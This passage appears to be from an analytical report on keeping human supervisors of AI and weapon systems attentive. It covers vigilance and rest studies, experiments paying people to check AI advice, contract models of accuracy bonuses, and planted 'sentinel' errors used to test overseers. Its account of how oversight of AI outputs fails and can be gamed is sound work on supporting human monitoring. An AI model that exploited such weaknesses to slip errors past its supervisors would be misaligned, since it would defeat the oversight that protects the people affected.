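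*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested the effect of rest during a very short, demanding task. The 266 students watched a small oval flash every 1.2 seconds, either 20 or 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen, and pressed a key when it was 25 millimetres away. After just under two minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes while a countdown showed the time remaining. Another group spent the interval watching for a rare letter, and a third continued with the ovals. All then did a final block of the original task.

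Helton and Russell measured accuracy with A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Accuracy rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the rested group and fell from 0.908 to 0.883 in the group that continued the same task. The students who had switched to letters lost almost as much accuracy as those who had not switched, though their responses slowed less. This suggests that moving from one screen to another may not give an operator a rest. In a second experiment with 521 students and longer blocks, performance was again best after rest and worst after continuous work.

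Compared with carrying on, the rest improved performance by about 0.04 on this scale. The €30 offer in the 80-minute experiment raised A′ by 0.024 for ten minutes. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and a proper test would assign people at random to money, rest, both or neither. But the evidence for rest is stronger, because Helton and Russell had a comparison group and many more participants. Their result also fits the Fort Bliss finding that regular ten-minute breaks kept detection high.

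Rest has limits too. Reteig and colleagues cite evidence that performance can fall more steeply after a break. Each break at a console also requires a second qualified person, who has to learn what is on the screen during the handover. But a break doesn't give anyone a reason to raise false alarms or conceal a miss.

What people do during a break may also matter. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* (2026) reports that people put more effort into a boring paid task after a short, interesting activity than after a neutral one, even when the pay had gone down. Their performance improved modestly.

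### Depletion or a choice about effort

The two main explanations of the vigilance decrement are that people's supply of attention runs down and that they choose to direct it elsewhere. Neither explanation fits all of these results.

The rewarded groups in the 2014 experiment did not decline faster than the unrewarded group. They should have if attention drew on a supply that ran down faster the harder people worked. People who faced a large loss in a familiar task did not measurably decline for ten minutes. People who had been working for an hour improved when someone offered them €30, although an offer should not restore a supply that has run out.

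The choice explanation does not easily account for the decline in attention under small losses. Each mountain was worth 25 cents throughout the session, so someone weighing the value of the next response had no reason to let attention slip. To explain the decline, Esterman and colleagues have to assume that people respond to the total still at stake, or that the effort comes to feel more burdensome. The explanation also does not easily account for the end of the 80-minute task, when accuracy fell sharply while people still rated their motivation about as highly as at the beginning. However, those ratings came from only 21 people and had started to slip again.

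The effect of rest fits the depletion explanation most naturally, and Helton and Russell interpret their results that way. But the choice explanation can also account for it, because a break gives people a chance to think about the other things that had been tempting them. It is harder for a simple boredom explanation to account for why switching to letters improved accuracy so little.

The hybrid explanation, in which people save some capacity until a reward justifies using it, seems the best fit. Reteig and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. If it is correct, a bonus can bring out unused effort, but how long the effect lasts depends on how much the person was holding back. More money would do little for someone already working close to their limit, who would benefit more from having another person take over.

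### From ten-minute tasks to a weapons console

These experiments measure performance more precisely than Bergum and Lehr did, but most of their tasks are less like working at a weapons console than the Fort Bliss lamp task was. The Boston participants saw about 75 mountains in ten minutes. An operator whose system errs once in 1,000 recommendations would have to see 75,000 recommendations to see as many errors. With so few errors, the operator gets little feedback, little practice at responding, and hardly any chance to earn a detection bonus.

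The longest of these tasks lasted a little over two hours, so, like the Fort Bliss series, they provide little evidence about a bonus that continues for months. A surprise offer would also stop being a surprise if it were repeated. The experiments therefore support paying for a short period of extra effort, such as the last part of an unusually long watch, more than they support a permanent scheme.

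Most participants were students, many taking part for small payments or course credit. The results from Hanzal and colleagues suggest that such people may respond unusually strongly to money because they care little about the task. Operators know that a mistake could kill someone, so a bonus should draw less extra effort from them, though a long run of uneventful shifts may weaken their motivation too.

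The errors in these tasks were also easy to define, and a participant who was paying attention could usually tell a mountain from a city. Experiments that pay people to check an AI's advice come closer to the judgement operators have to make.

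## Experiments that pay people to check an AI's advice

Someone given a machine's advice has to decide whether checking it is worth the effort. Several recent experiments have offered people money for checking well. Bonuses for accuracy mostly had little effect. A bonus for working independently changed behaviour a great deal but did not clearly improve the answers.

### Why a careful person might accept worse advice

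Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct final answer earns a reward and an incorrect one costs a penalty. Solving also takes effort, which the model expresses in money. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), the two choices are worth, on average:

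accepting = P(AI) × reward − (1 − P(AI)) × penalty

solving = P(H) × reward − (1 − P(H)) × penalty − effort

Accepting equals P(AI) × (reward + penalty) − penalty, and solving equals P(H) × (reward + penalty) − penalty − effort. The separate penalty cancels, so the person does better by accepting whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − effort / (reward + penalty).

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny. Solving it is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 80% of the time should therefore accept advice from an AI that is right only 64% of the time. That person would be over-relying on the AI even while judging its accuracy correctly.

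Effort matters less when the stakes are higher. If the reward is 60 pence, the last term is less than 2 percentage points. It should be close to zero for an operator who fully weighs the lives at risk. If such an operator approves a bad recommendation, a lack of time or information is a more likely reason than reluctance to make an effort.

Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus for correct answers that people reach themselves. If P(H) is the chance that a person's own answer is correct, the bonus adds P(H) × bonus to the expected value of solving the problem. It exactly offsets the effort when it equals effort / P(H), which is 1.25 pence in the example. A larger bonus encourages people to solve problems that the AI would have answered better.

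### Three pay rules for the same task

To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI's answer and its confidence appeared beside each photograph. Participants could accept the answer or move to a second screen and choose a category themselves.

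The researchers chose photographs so that the AI and earlier human annotators would each be right about half the time overall. People and the AI did equally well on ten of the photographs, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on another ten.

Each pay rule applied to 60 participants. The first group earned an ordinary accuracy bonus of 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had solved the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 6 pence for solving the photograph themselves, but only on the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn up to £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part.

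| Result | Accuracy bonus only | Fixed bonus for solving | Targeted bonus for solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people and the AI do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Correct where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
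| Correct where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but mostly on photographs where the AI does better than people and accepting its advice was the better choice. Acceptance of those fell from 73.4% in the first group to 29.7% under the fixed bonus and 52.3% under the targeted one. Where people do better than the AI, the first group already solved 78% of the photographs, and acceptance fell only from 22.1% to 15.4% under the fixed bonus and 13.1% under the targeted one. Accepting was not always careless, either, because participants could look at the photograph and agree with the AI before accepting.

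The targeted bonus also slowed people down and raised the mental workload they reported. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in that group, compared with 16.3 with the accuracy bonus alone and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer with a queue of cases might therefore prefer one of the other bonuses, even though people were less accurate with them.

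The fixed bonus was probably too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it so that a person would earn the same by accepting everything as by solving everything, assuming each solution took 20 seconds. But people in the fixed-bonus group averaged about 11 seconds per photograph, even though they solved most of them. At that speed, someone who solved everything and got half right would earn about 80 pence, compared with 45 pence for someone who accepted everything.

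### Collecting the bonus by repeating the AI's answer

The AI's answer disappeared when participants moved to the second screen, but they could still enter the same category and collect the bonus if it was correct. Some wrote that they did this when they agreed with the AI, because solving paid more.

The rise from 17.3% to 45.4% probably overstates this gaming, because the measure also counts people who worked out the answer themselves and agreed with the AI. If the percentages refer to all photographs, the first group matched the AI on about 35% of those they solved. At the same rate, the fixed-bonus group would have reached 30% by solving more photographs. The bonus also led people to solve photographs on which they would previously have agreed with the AI and accepted its answer, so even honest solvers would have matched it more often.

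Accuracy on the ten photographs where the AI does better also suggests copying. The selection rules imply that the AI was right about all ten, and earlier annotators had mostly disagreed about what these photographs showed. The fixed-bonus group accepted far fewer of the AI's answers on them but was slightly more accurate. Many of its members presumably took the longer route of giving the AI's answer themselves instead of accepting it.

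Copying a correct answer does no direct harm, but the employer pays extra for an answer it already has and gets a misleading record. At a weapons console, a log showing 87 independent reviews for every 100 recommendations would reassure a commander, even if the operator had re-entered many of the system's classifications.

A bonus for detecting the AI's errors would prevent this form of gaming, because people could never earn it by repeating the AI's answer. It would still need a deduction for false alarms. None of the experiments in this section tested such a bonus.

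### How much of the result is reliable

The accuracy differences are small, yet Holstein and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence for them. They measure the size of a difference with d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The usual test statistic, t, is the gap divided by its standard error, and researchers generally want it to be above about 2. For two groups of 60 people, t is d × √30, or about 5.5 times d.

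| Comparison with the accuracy bonus alone | d | Reported t | Ordinary t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, fixed bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Overall accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people do better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, fixed bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Solving but giving the AI's answer, fixed bonus | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |

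The discrepancy seems to come from the weighting. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results they could measure more precisely. Each person's weight was n / (p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of photographs completed and p is the person's accuracy or acceptance rate. Someone who completed 25 photographs with 64% accuracy has a weight of about 110, so the weights in a group of 60 add up to roughly 6,500.

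Such weights should determine only how much each person counts relative to the others. If they are entered as numbers of people, the test is run as if each group had about 6,500 members instead of 60. Using the summed weights as group sizes in the standard formula gives a t of about −5.9 for the fixed bonus and 4.9 for the targeted one, almost exactly what the paper reports. This error is inferred from the arithmetic, but it is hard to see how else groups of 60 could produce such large values.

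The weighting also distorts the averages, because it gives especially large weights to people who accepted everything or nothing. Under the targeted bonus, acceptance was 10.1% on photographs that carried the bonus and 45.2% on the rest. Each kind made up half the set, so average acceptance should be around 28% rather than 19.9%, though that is still a large fall from 50.5%.

The changes in acceptance and in matching the AI's answer are therefore statistically significant by an ordinary test, but the differences in overall accuracy are not. A gap of one percentage point in accuracy would be only about 0.6 standard errors, even if each of the roughly 1,500 photographs in each group counted as an independent observation.

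The improvement from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people do better is harder to judge. The ordinary test gives a t of 1.4. Treating each photograph as a separate observation gives about 2.3, but that overstates the evidence because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The gain is plausible, since the AI was apparently wrong about all ten of these photographs and solving more of them should help. A larger experiment is needed before anyone relies on this result.

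### Accuracy bonuses in larger studies

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked them to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

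A random half of the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The offer did not improve accuracy. People offered the bonus rejected slightly more figures, including correct ones, but Beck and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter.

They suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The results for different kinds of error favour the last explanation. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, fewer than the half they would have caught by answering at random. Most people who missed these errors must have believed that the figure was right, and a bonus would not change that belief.

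Adding effort had a clearer effect than adding money. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half did. The model of Holstein and colleagues predicts this result when disagreeing takes more effort. A weapons console that requires a written justification for each override, but not for each approval, would similarly discourage overrides.

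Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offered a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked Prolific workers to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, the company's AI model. Workers earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and were right about at least 80% of them. Some worked alone, while others saw search results and quotations found by an AI fact-checker, and some of those also saw its reasoning and verdict.

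The results cover 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Without its help, workers were 67.3% accurate on normal pay and 68.9% accurate with the bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had search results and quotations, workers were 73.3% accurate on normal pay and 72.4% accurate with the bonus. The bonus also did not stop workers from following the AI's verdict when it was wrong.

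The only favourable result was on sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, where unaided workers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, a barely statistically significant increase. Since their overall accuracy hardly changed, their accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen from about 71% to 70%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the money helped on harder examples, but with this many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

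The bonus led workers to spend longer on each sentence but did not make them noticeably more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the groups that had both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than those without the bonus.

Under the 80% threshold, workers who understood the rule would also earn more by working slowly and stopping early. A worker who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six sentences right. At the typical pace of 14 sentences an hour, the same worker would need 12 correct answers and have only a 16% chance of getting them. Part of the slower pace may therefore be a response to the rule rather than a sign of greater care.

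In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) divided 307 people who labelled images into six groups with different instructions and pay. People with an additional financial incentive did significantly better. Those with clear rules did 14% better than those with vague standards, and the group with both clear rules and the incentive was the most accurate, at 87.5%. Clear rules were a cheaper way to improve accuracy than the incentive. The participants labelled the images themselves, so the study shows that pay can improve careful work but not that it reduces overreliance.

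### Why the results differ

Holstein and colleagues paid people for choosing to solve a problem, which anyone can do at once, and people did it far more often. Beck and colleagues and Jain and colleagues paid people only for being right, which takes more than a decision to try. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Ho and colleagues that performance pay improves online work only where extra effort improves the result. Extra effort may improve the labelling of images by a clear rule, but it doesn't help people spot a mistake in emissions accounting if they don't know the rules.

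The size of the payment mattered less than how directly it followed from each decision. In the photograph experiment, an answer that took about ten seconds could earn an extra 3 or 6 pence. The prize for checking emissions figures was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, or less than a penny per table, and each table took nearly a minute. The fact-checking bonus was large, but a worker who was sure to miss or pass the threshold gained nothing by checking the next sentence more carefully.

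A bonus can also add little if people are already trying. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that the researchers considered an accuracy bonus but found that workers did well enough without one because they wanted their work approved.

None of these experiments took money away for wrong answers, although penalties play the same role as rewards in the model. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a 400-participant trial that varies the penalty. Participants count objects in pictures, earn 25 cents for each correct answer, and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one. The AI is right two thirds of the time. If checking costs effort worth 5 cents, the model predicts that people will accept unchecked answers from an AI up to 13 percentage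 points less accurate than they are under the smallest penalty, but only up to 8 points under the largest. The trial was due to finish on 7 October 2026 and had no published results yet.

### Accountability without money

Employers can raise the stakes of a decision without changing anyone's pay. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people who worked with an automated aid on a simulated flight task. They counted how often participants failed to respond to a problem because the aid did not point it out, and how often they followed the aid's advice when more reliable information contradicted it. Participants made fewer of these errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

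People who must justify a decision have a reason to look at the evidence, and repeating the machine's answer is a weak justification. The result from Skitka and colleagues also fits the Fort Bliss experiments, in which visits from a superior improved detection far more than paying 20 cents a signal did. But Skitka and colleagues did not compare accountability with money, and their participants, like the Fort Bliss trainees, could not conceal an error.

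### Confident advice and rare errors

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of 181 professional recruiters reviewing job applications, presents a model which predicts that a better AI can produce worse joint results, because people have less reason to stay attentive.

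The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people, together with its prediction. The targeted bonus applies the same logic by paying people to think only when the AI is unsure. This approach makes sense if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well and an occasional confident error does little damage.

Neither condition is safe to assume in air defence. A system might confidently classify a friendly aircraft as hostile because the aircraft's identification equipment has failed. A targeted bonus would pay the operator nothing extra for checking that classification. If the employer funded the bonus as Holstein and colleagues did, by halving the ordinary reward for a correct answer, the operator would have less financial reason to check than under a plain accuracy bonus. In their experiment, accuracy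 did not fall on photographs without the extra bonus, but the AI was usually right about those.

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be at a weapons console. The AI was wrong about half the photographs and four of the seven emissions figures that counted, so participants could expect checking to make a difference. If a weapon system errs once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator with a fixed bonus for independent answers could copy its classification every time and collect the bonus on the 999 that were correct, and the log would show 1,000 independent checks.

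## Why accuracy bonuses cost more as the machine improves, and the proposal to plant errors

An accuracy bonus pays for every correct output, including those the machine got right without help. As the machine improves, the supervisor's checking changes fewer outputs, so the employer has to offer more per output to make checking worth the supervisor's effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, running the AI unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even where people and AI together would do best.

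An earlier field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives the last option some support. Recruiters who received lower-quality AI recommendations spent longer on each résumé and judged the applications more accurately than recruiters with better AI. However, the experiment varied the quality of the AI, not the pay.

### A bonus for every correct output

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give the paradox a general mathematical form. Their model looks at one recommendation at a time. The machine is wrong with probability p. The supervisor chooses an effort e between 0, which means approving the output unread, and 1, the most careful check possible. Effort has a cost c(e), which rises at least as fast with each further step. If the machine is wrong, the supervisor corrects it with probability q(e), which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort.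 The final output is wrong only if the machine errs and the supervisor misses it, so

accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. A little more effort raises accuracy at the rate p × q′(e), where q′(e) is how fast the correction probability rises with effort. It raises the supervisor's cost at the rate c′(e). A supervisor who weighs only money and effort will add effort until the gain matches the cost:

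R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

R has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort the same as p falls. The employer pays R on almost every output, so the expected cost grows in the same way. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment that rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because the reward for each checked output then has to be larger.

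For example, suppose the supervisor is indifferent to risk, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, with amounts in dollars. The condition becomes R × p = e. To get an effort of 0.8, which corrects four errors in five, the employer must offer a bonus of $8 per output when the machine errs once in ten recommendations and $800 when it errs once in 1,000. The effort costs the supervisor 32 cents in both cases.

Almost all of the $800 is wasted. A supervisor who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and earns an average of $799.20 per recommendation. A careful one averages $799.84, so the incentive to check is 64 cents.

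An employer could avoid the waste by paying a flat wage and fining the supervisor $800 for each wrong output. A careful supervisor lets through one error in 5,000 recommendations, so the expected fine is 16 cents per recommendation, and a wage of 48 cents per recommendation would cover both the fine and the effort. The theorem rules out this scheme by assuming that pay cannot be negative. This is reasonable, since one fine would take the wages for nearly 1,700 recommendations.

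The model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) leads to the same conclusion. In it, a worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which sometimes does. If pay cannot be negative, the reward for a good result must be at least the extra cost of high effort divided by the chance that low effort fails. When low effort means approving an AI's output unread, that chance is p. Fahn and colleagues predict that some firms will give up on careful work and offer low-paid, low-effort jobs, even where careful work would create more value.

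The example shows how large that loss could be. Checking with an effort of 0.8 prevents 0.8 errors per 1,000 recommendations, so it is worth its cost of 32 cents per recommendation whenever an error does more than $400 of damage. But if the employer can use only an accuracy bonus, supervising the machine saves money only when each error costs at least about $1 million.

Bastani and Cachon propose changing the work more than the pay. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the example, halving the effort required halves the bonus, but the bonus is still $400. Both researchers also favour AI that is predictably weak at some tasks. If all the machine's errors fell within a known 1% of recommendations, its error rate there would be one in ten, and an $8 bonus paid only on those cases would average about 8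 cents per recommendation. This would not help with unexpected errors, such as a confident misclassification of a friendly aircraft.

### Rules that reward near-perfect accuracy

An employer might hope to save money with a more elaborate rule, such as a prize for exceeding a threshold. Yin and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for any payment that depends only on which outputs were correct and never falls when more of them are. If u is the supervisor's utility of money, meaning how much a given sum is worth to them, then

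expected pay ≥ u⁻¹(C × log(1/p)),

where u⁻¹ converts utility back into money.

The logarithm appears because a curved rule can pay little for ordinary accuracy and rise steeply only near perfection. If the machine's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the same effort improves accuracy by a tenth as much, so pay has to rise ten times as steeply. But the gap between the machine's accuracy and perfection is also a tenth as wide. Because the slope is ten times as steep over a tenth of the distance, every tenfold improvement in the machine adds the same amount to the minimum.

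This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p. In the example, it is 63 cents at an error rate of one in ten and $1.36 at one in 1,000. Yin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear rules cannot avoid the growth in cost, but their proof requires a single rule to sustain effort at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can design a rule for it.

Suppose the employer pays $977 for each run of 1,000 recommendations without a wrong output. If the machine errs once in 1,000, the supervisor's optimal effort is 0.8, as before. The chance of a clean run is then 82%, and the expected cost is 80 cents per recommendation, which is below the supposed minimum. If the machine improves to one error in 10,000 and the bonus stays the same, effort drops to about 0.09. The employer can restore effort to 0.8 at the same expected cost per recommendation by lengthening the run to 10,000 and raising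 the prize tenfold.

Accuracy-based pay therefore becomes expensive when the rule stays fixed or covers too few outputs, but not in every case. A prize for a clean run also requires someone to establish whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, and a supervisor who notices a mistake near the end of the run could lose $977 by reporting it.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to reward effort on errors that the employer controls. For a random share r of tasks, the employer makes the machine give a wrong output and pays a bonus b if the supervisor corrects it. They call these sentinel tasks. The supervisor cannot tell in advance which outputs are plants and so chooses an effort that satisfies

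r × u(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

This condition does not depend on the machine's own error rate, so the incentive stays the same however good the machine becomes. An ordinary spot check lacks this advantage. The employer also knows the right answer, but the machine's answer is usually right, so the supervisor can usually pass by agreeing with it.

In the example, if errors are planted in 2% of tasks, it takes a bonus of $40 for each one corrected to produce an effort of 0.8. The supervisor then corrects four in five planted errors, so the expected cost per task is 0.02 × $40 × 0.8, or 64 cents, plus the base wage and the cost of planting the errors. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans in a similar way.

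### Paying for real catches

Both theorems apply to payments that depend only on whether the final output is correct. They don't cover a bonus for detecting real errors, which also depends on whether the machine was wrong. The condition for a bonus D per catch is D × p × q′(e) = c′(e), so at one error in 1,000 the bonus must again be $800. But the employer pays it only 0.8 times per 1,000 recommendations, so the expected cost is 64 cents per recommendation, the same as with planted errors. An employer can therefore keep the average cost from rising by paying for corrections instead of correct outputs, without planting errors.

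Real errors are rare, so pay for catching them varies more than pay for catching planted ones. Over 2,000 recommendations, both schemes pay an average of $1,280. A supervisor with 40 planted errors would usually earn between about $1,080 and $1,480. A supervisor paid for catching real errors would see about two and, despite working just as hard, would have a 20% chance of earning nothing.

Supervisors who dislike risk would want compensation for this. The table compares the schemes for a supervisor whose utility is the square root of the payment, so a bonus has to be four times as large to feel twice as valuable.

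| Scheme, with one real error in 1,000 and effort of 0.8 | Bonus, indifferent to risk | Expected cost per task | Bonus, square-root utility | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus | $800 | $799.84 | $640,000 | $639,872 |
| Detection bonus for real errors | $800 | $0.64 | $640,000 | $512 |
| Bonus for planted errors, 2% of tasks | $40 | $0.64 | $1,600 | $25.60 |

With square-root utility, paying for real catches costs 20 times as much as paying for planted ones, because planted errors are 20 times as common as real ones. The model probably exaggerates the difference, because it values the pay for each task separately, as if the supervisor had no other income. A real employee has a salary and can average good months with bad ones. Planted errors would still make earnings steadier.

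Planting errors also lets the employer count misses without relying on anyone to admit them, because it knows where every planted error is. A real error that a supervisor misses is never recorded if nobody discovers that the machine was wrong.

### When supervisors recognise the plants

The scheme depends on supervisors not knowing which errors are planted. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the machine's own past mistakes, which should look like any other error, or altering correct outputs in plausible ways. They add that slightly obvious planted errors can still work in a task such as proofreading, where finding an error takes most of the effort, as long as the supervisor has to read carefully to find them.

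Yin and colleagues also argue that imperfectly disguised plants weaken the incentive without destroying it. The incentive depends on r, the probability that the supervisor assigns to an ordinary-looking task being a plant. In the example, if r is 1.6% instead of 2%, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and a $50 bonus would restore it. They say the scheme fails only if supervisors can identify every plant before making any effort.

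However, it can become nearly useless well before that point. Suppose supervisors recognise nine plants in ten at a glance. Any task they don't recognise as a plant then has about a 0.2% chance of being one, and a $40 bonus produces an effort of 0.08. Supervisors would correct only 8% of the machine's real errors, but the employer would see them correct about 91% of the plants. Restoring the effort to 0.8 would take a bonus of about $390 and cost $7.70 per task, 12 times the original amount.

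The employer may also run short of past mistakes to plant. If 2% of tasks contain a planted error, 1,000 tasks use 20 past mistakes, while the machine makes about one new error, which somebody has to discover before the employer can use it. Supervisors would see the same mistakes repeatedly and might learn to recognise them. The machine's next serious failure may also look unlike any of them.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated workers. The main task was to estimate public approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, using paid human labels to correct an AI's predictions. Planted errors, combined with a method for choosing which cases to label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% compared with three other methods. On a set of protein data, the saving was about 70%. The scheme still did better when the simulated workers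 underestimated the share of planted errors by a fifth, or put in only 25% to 75% of the expected effort.

Because the simulated workers were set to correct errors exactly as often as the model predicts, these results are little guide to how people would respond. The savings may also be overstated. The published algorithm omits the bonus when calculating how many labels the budget can buy, although at the recommended settings the bonus costs as much as the base wage. If the code does the same, each label costs about twice the amount used in the calculation, and a saving of 80% would shrink to about 60%.

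### Unknown error rates and fading skill

The model assumes that supervisors know how often the machine errs. In practice they have to guess, and their effort depends on that guess. If the machine errs once in 1,000 recommendations but the supervisor thinks it errs once in 10,000, an $800 detection bonus produces an effort of only 0.08. Experience may not correct the mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they do not explore enough. Planted errors have an advantage here because the employer sets their frequency and can tell supervisors what it is, although supervisors have to believe the employer.

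The model also treats the correction probability q(e) as fixed, although supervisors who rarely see an error may become worse at spotting one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss of skill. People learn when the machine fails while they are doing the work themselves, and they lose skill when they leave the work to the machine. To keep their skill from declining, they must do at least this share of the work themselves:

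minimum share = γ / (φ × π + γ),

where π is the machine's failure rate, φ is how fast failures build skill and γ is how fast skill fades. As the machine improves, π falls and the minimum share rises.

Planted errors could provide some of the missing practice. Suppose γ is a hundredth of φ and the machine fails once in 1,000 tasks. Supervisors would then have to do 91% of the work themselves to stay skilled. Planting errors in 2% of tasks would reduce that share to 32%, if planted errors taught supervisors as much as real failures do. Supervisors would need to find out afterwards which planted errors they had missed, so an employer who used the errors only to calculate pay would lose this benefit.

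### Limits on attention

In the model, effort on one task does not make the next one harder, and full effort catches every error. The vigilance experiments contradict the first assumption. Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures casts doubt on the second, because participants missed most of the errors that they could spot only by knowing the reporting rules. If a supervisor working as hard as possible can recognise only half of the machine's errors, no bonus will raise the correction rate to 80%.

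Yin and colleagues also assume that the supervisor cares about errors only because they affect pay. In the example, someone who would give up $800 to avoid letting an error through would make an effort of 0.8 without any bonus. An operator whose error might kill a friendly aircrew would presumably give up much more than that to avoid it.

### The missing false alarms

In the model, supervisors never reject a correct output, but real supervisors can. The proposed bonus would reward them for doing so, as would any detection bonus without a penalty for false alarms. When there are only two possible answers, a supervisor can correct every planted error by reversing every output without reading it. In the example, this earns 80 cents per task, while honest checking earns 64 cents and takes effort valued at 32 cents.

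A charge of about 50 cents for each false alarm would make honest checking the better choice again. To impose it, the employer must know which of the machine's ordinary outputs were correct. If the employer can tell for only one in ten, the charge must be about $5. The employer could identify false alarms more easily by including some outputs it already knows to be correct.

Even without a bonus, planted errors change how readily a supervisor should report an error. Planting errors in 2% of tasks raises the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to about 2.1%. If all four outcomes carry equal weight, the best criterion for reporting an error falls from 999 to about 47. A supervisor with a d′ of 3 would then catch about 590 of every 1,000 real errors, up from 210. False alarms would rise from about 70 to 2,700 per million recommendations, or roughly seven more for each additional real error caught.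 Part of any improvement under the scheme may therefore come from supervisors expecting more errors rather than checking more closely.

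## Airport screeners, rare threats and pay tied to test scores

Airport screeners already work with planted errors like those Yin and colleagues propose, and their job is the civilian one that most resembles supervising a weapon system. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that threats turn up in well under 1% of bags. Missing a bomb could kill everyone on an aircraft, while stopping too many harmless bags holds up the queue.

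Airport screening differs from air defence in what the machine does. Some X-ray machines mark suspected explosives, but others only produce an image, so the screener is looking for a weapon rather than for an error in the machine's output. Screeners can also settle a doubt easily by having a colleague open the bag, while air-defence operators cannot look inside an aircraft.

### Why people miss rare threats

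Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), it also occurs among officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for airport screening.

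People also seem to miss rarer kinds of threat more often. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see.

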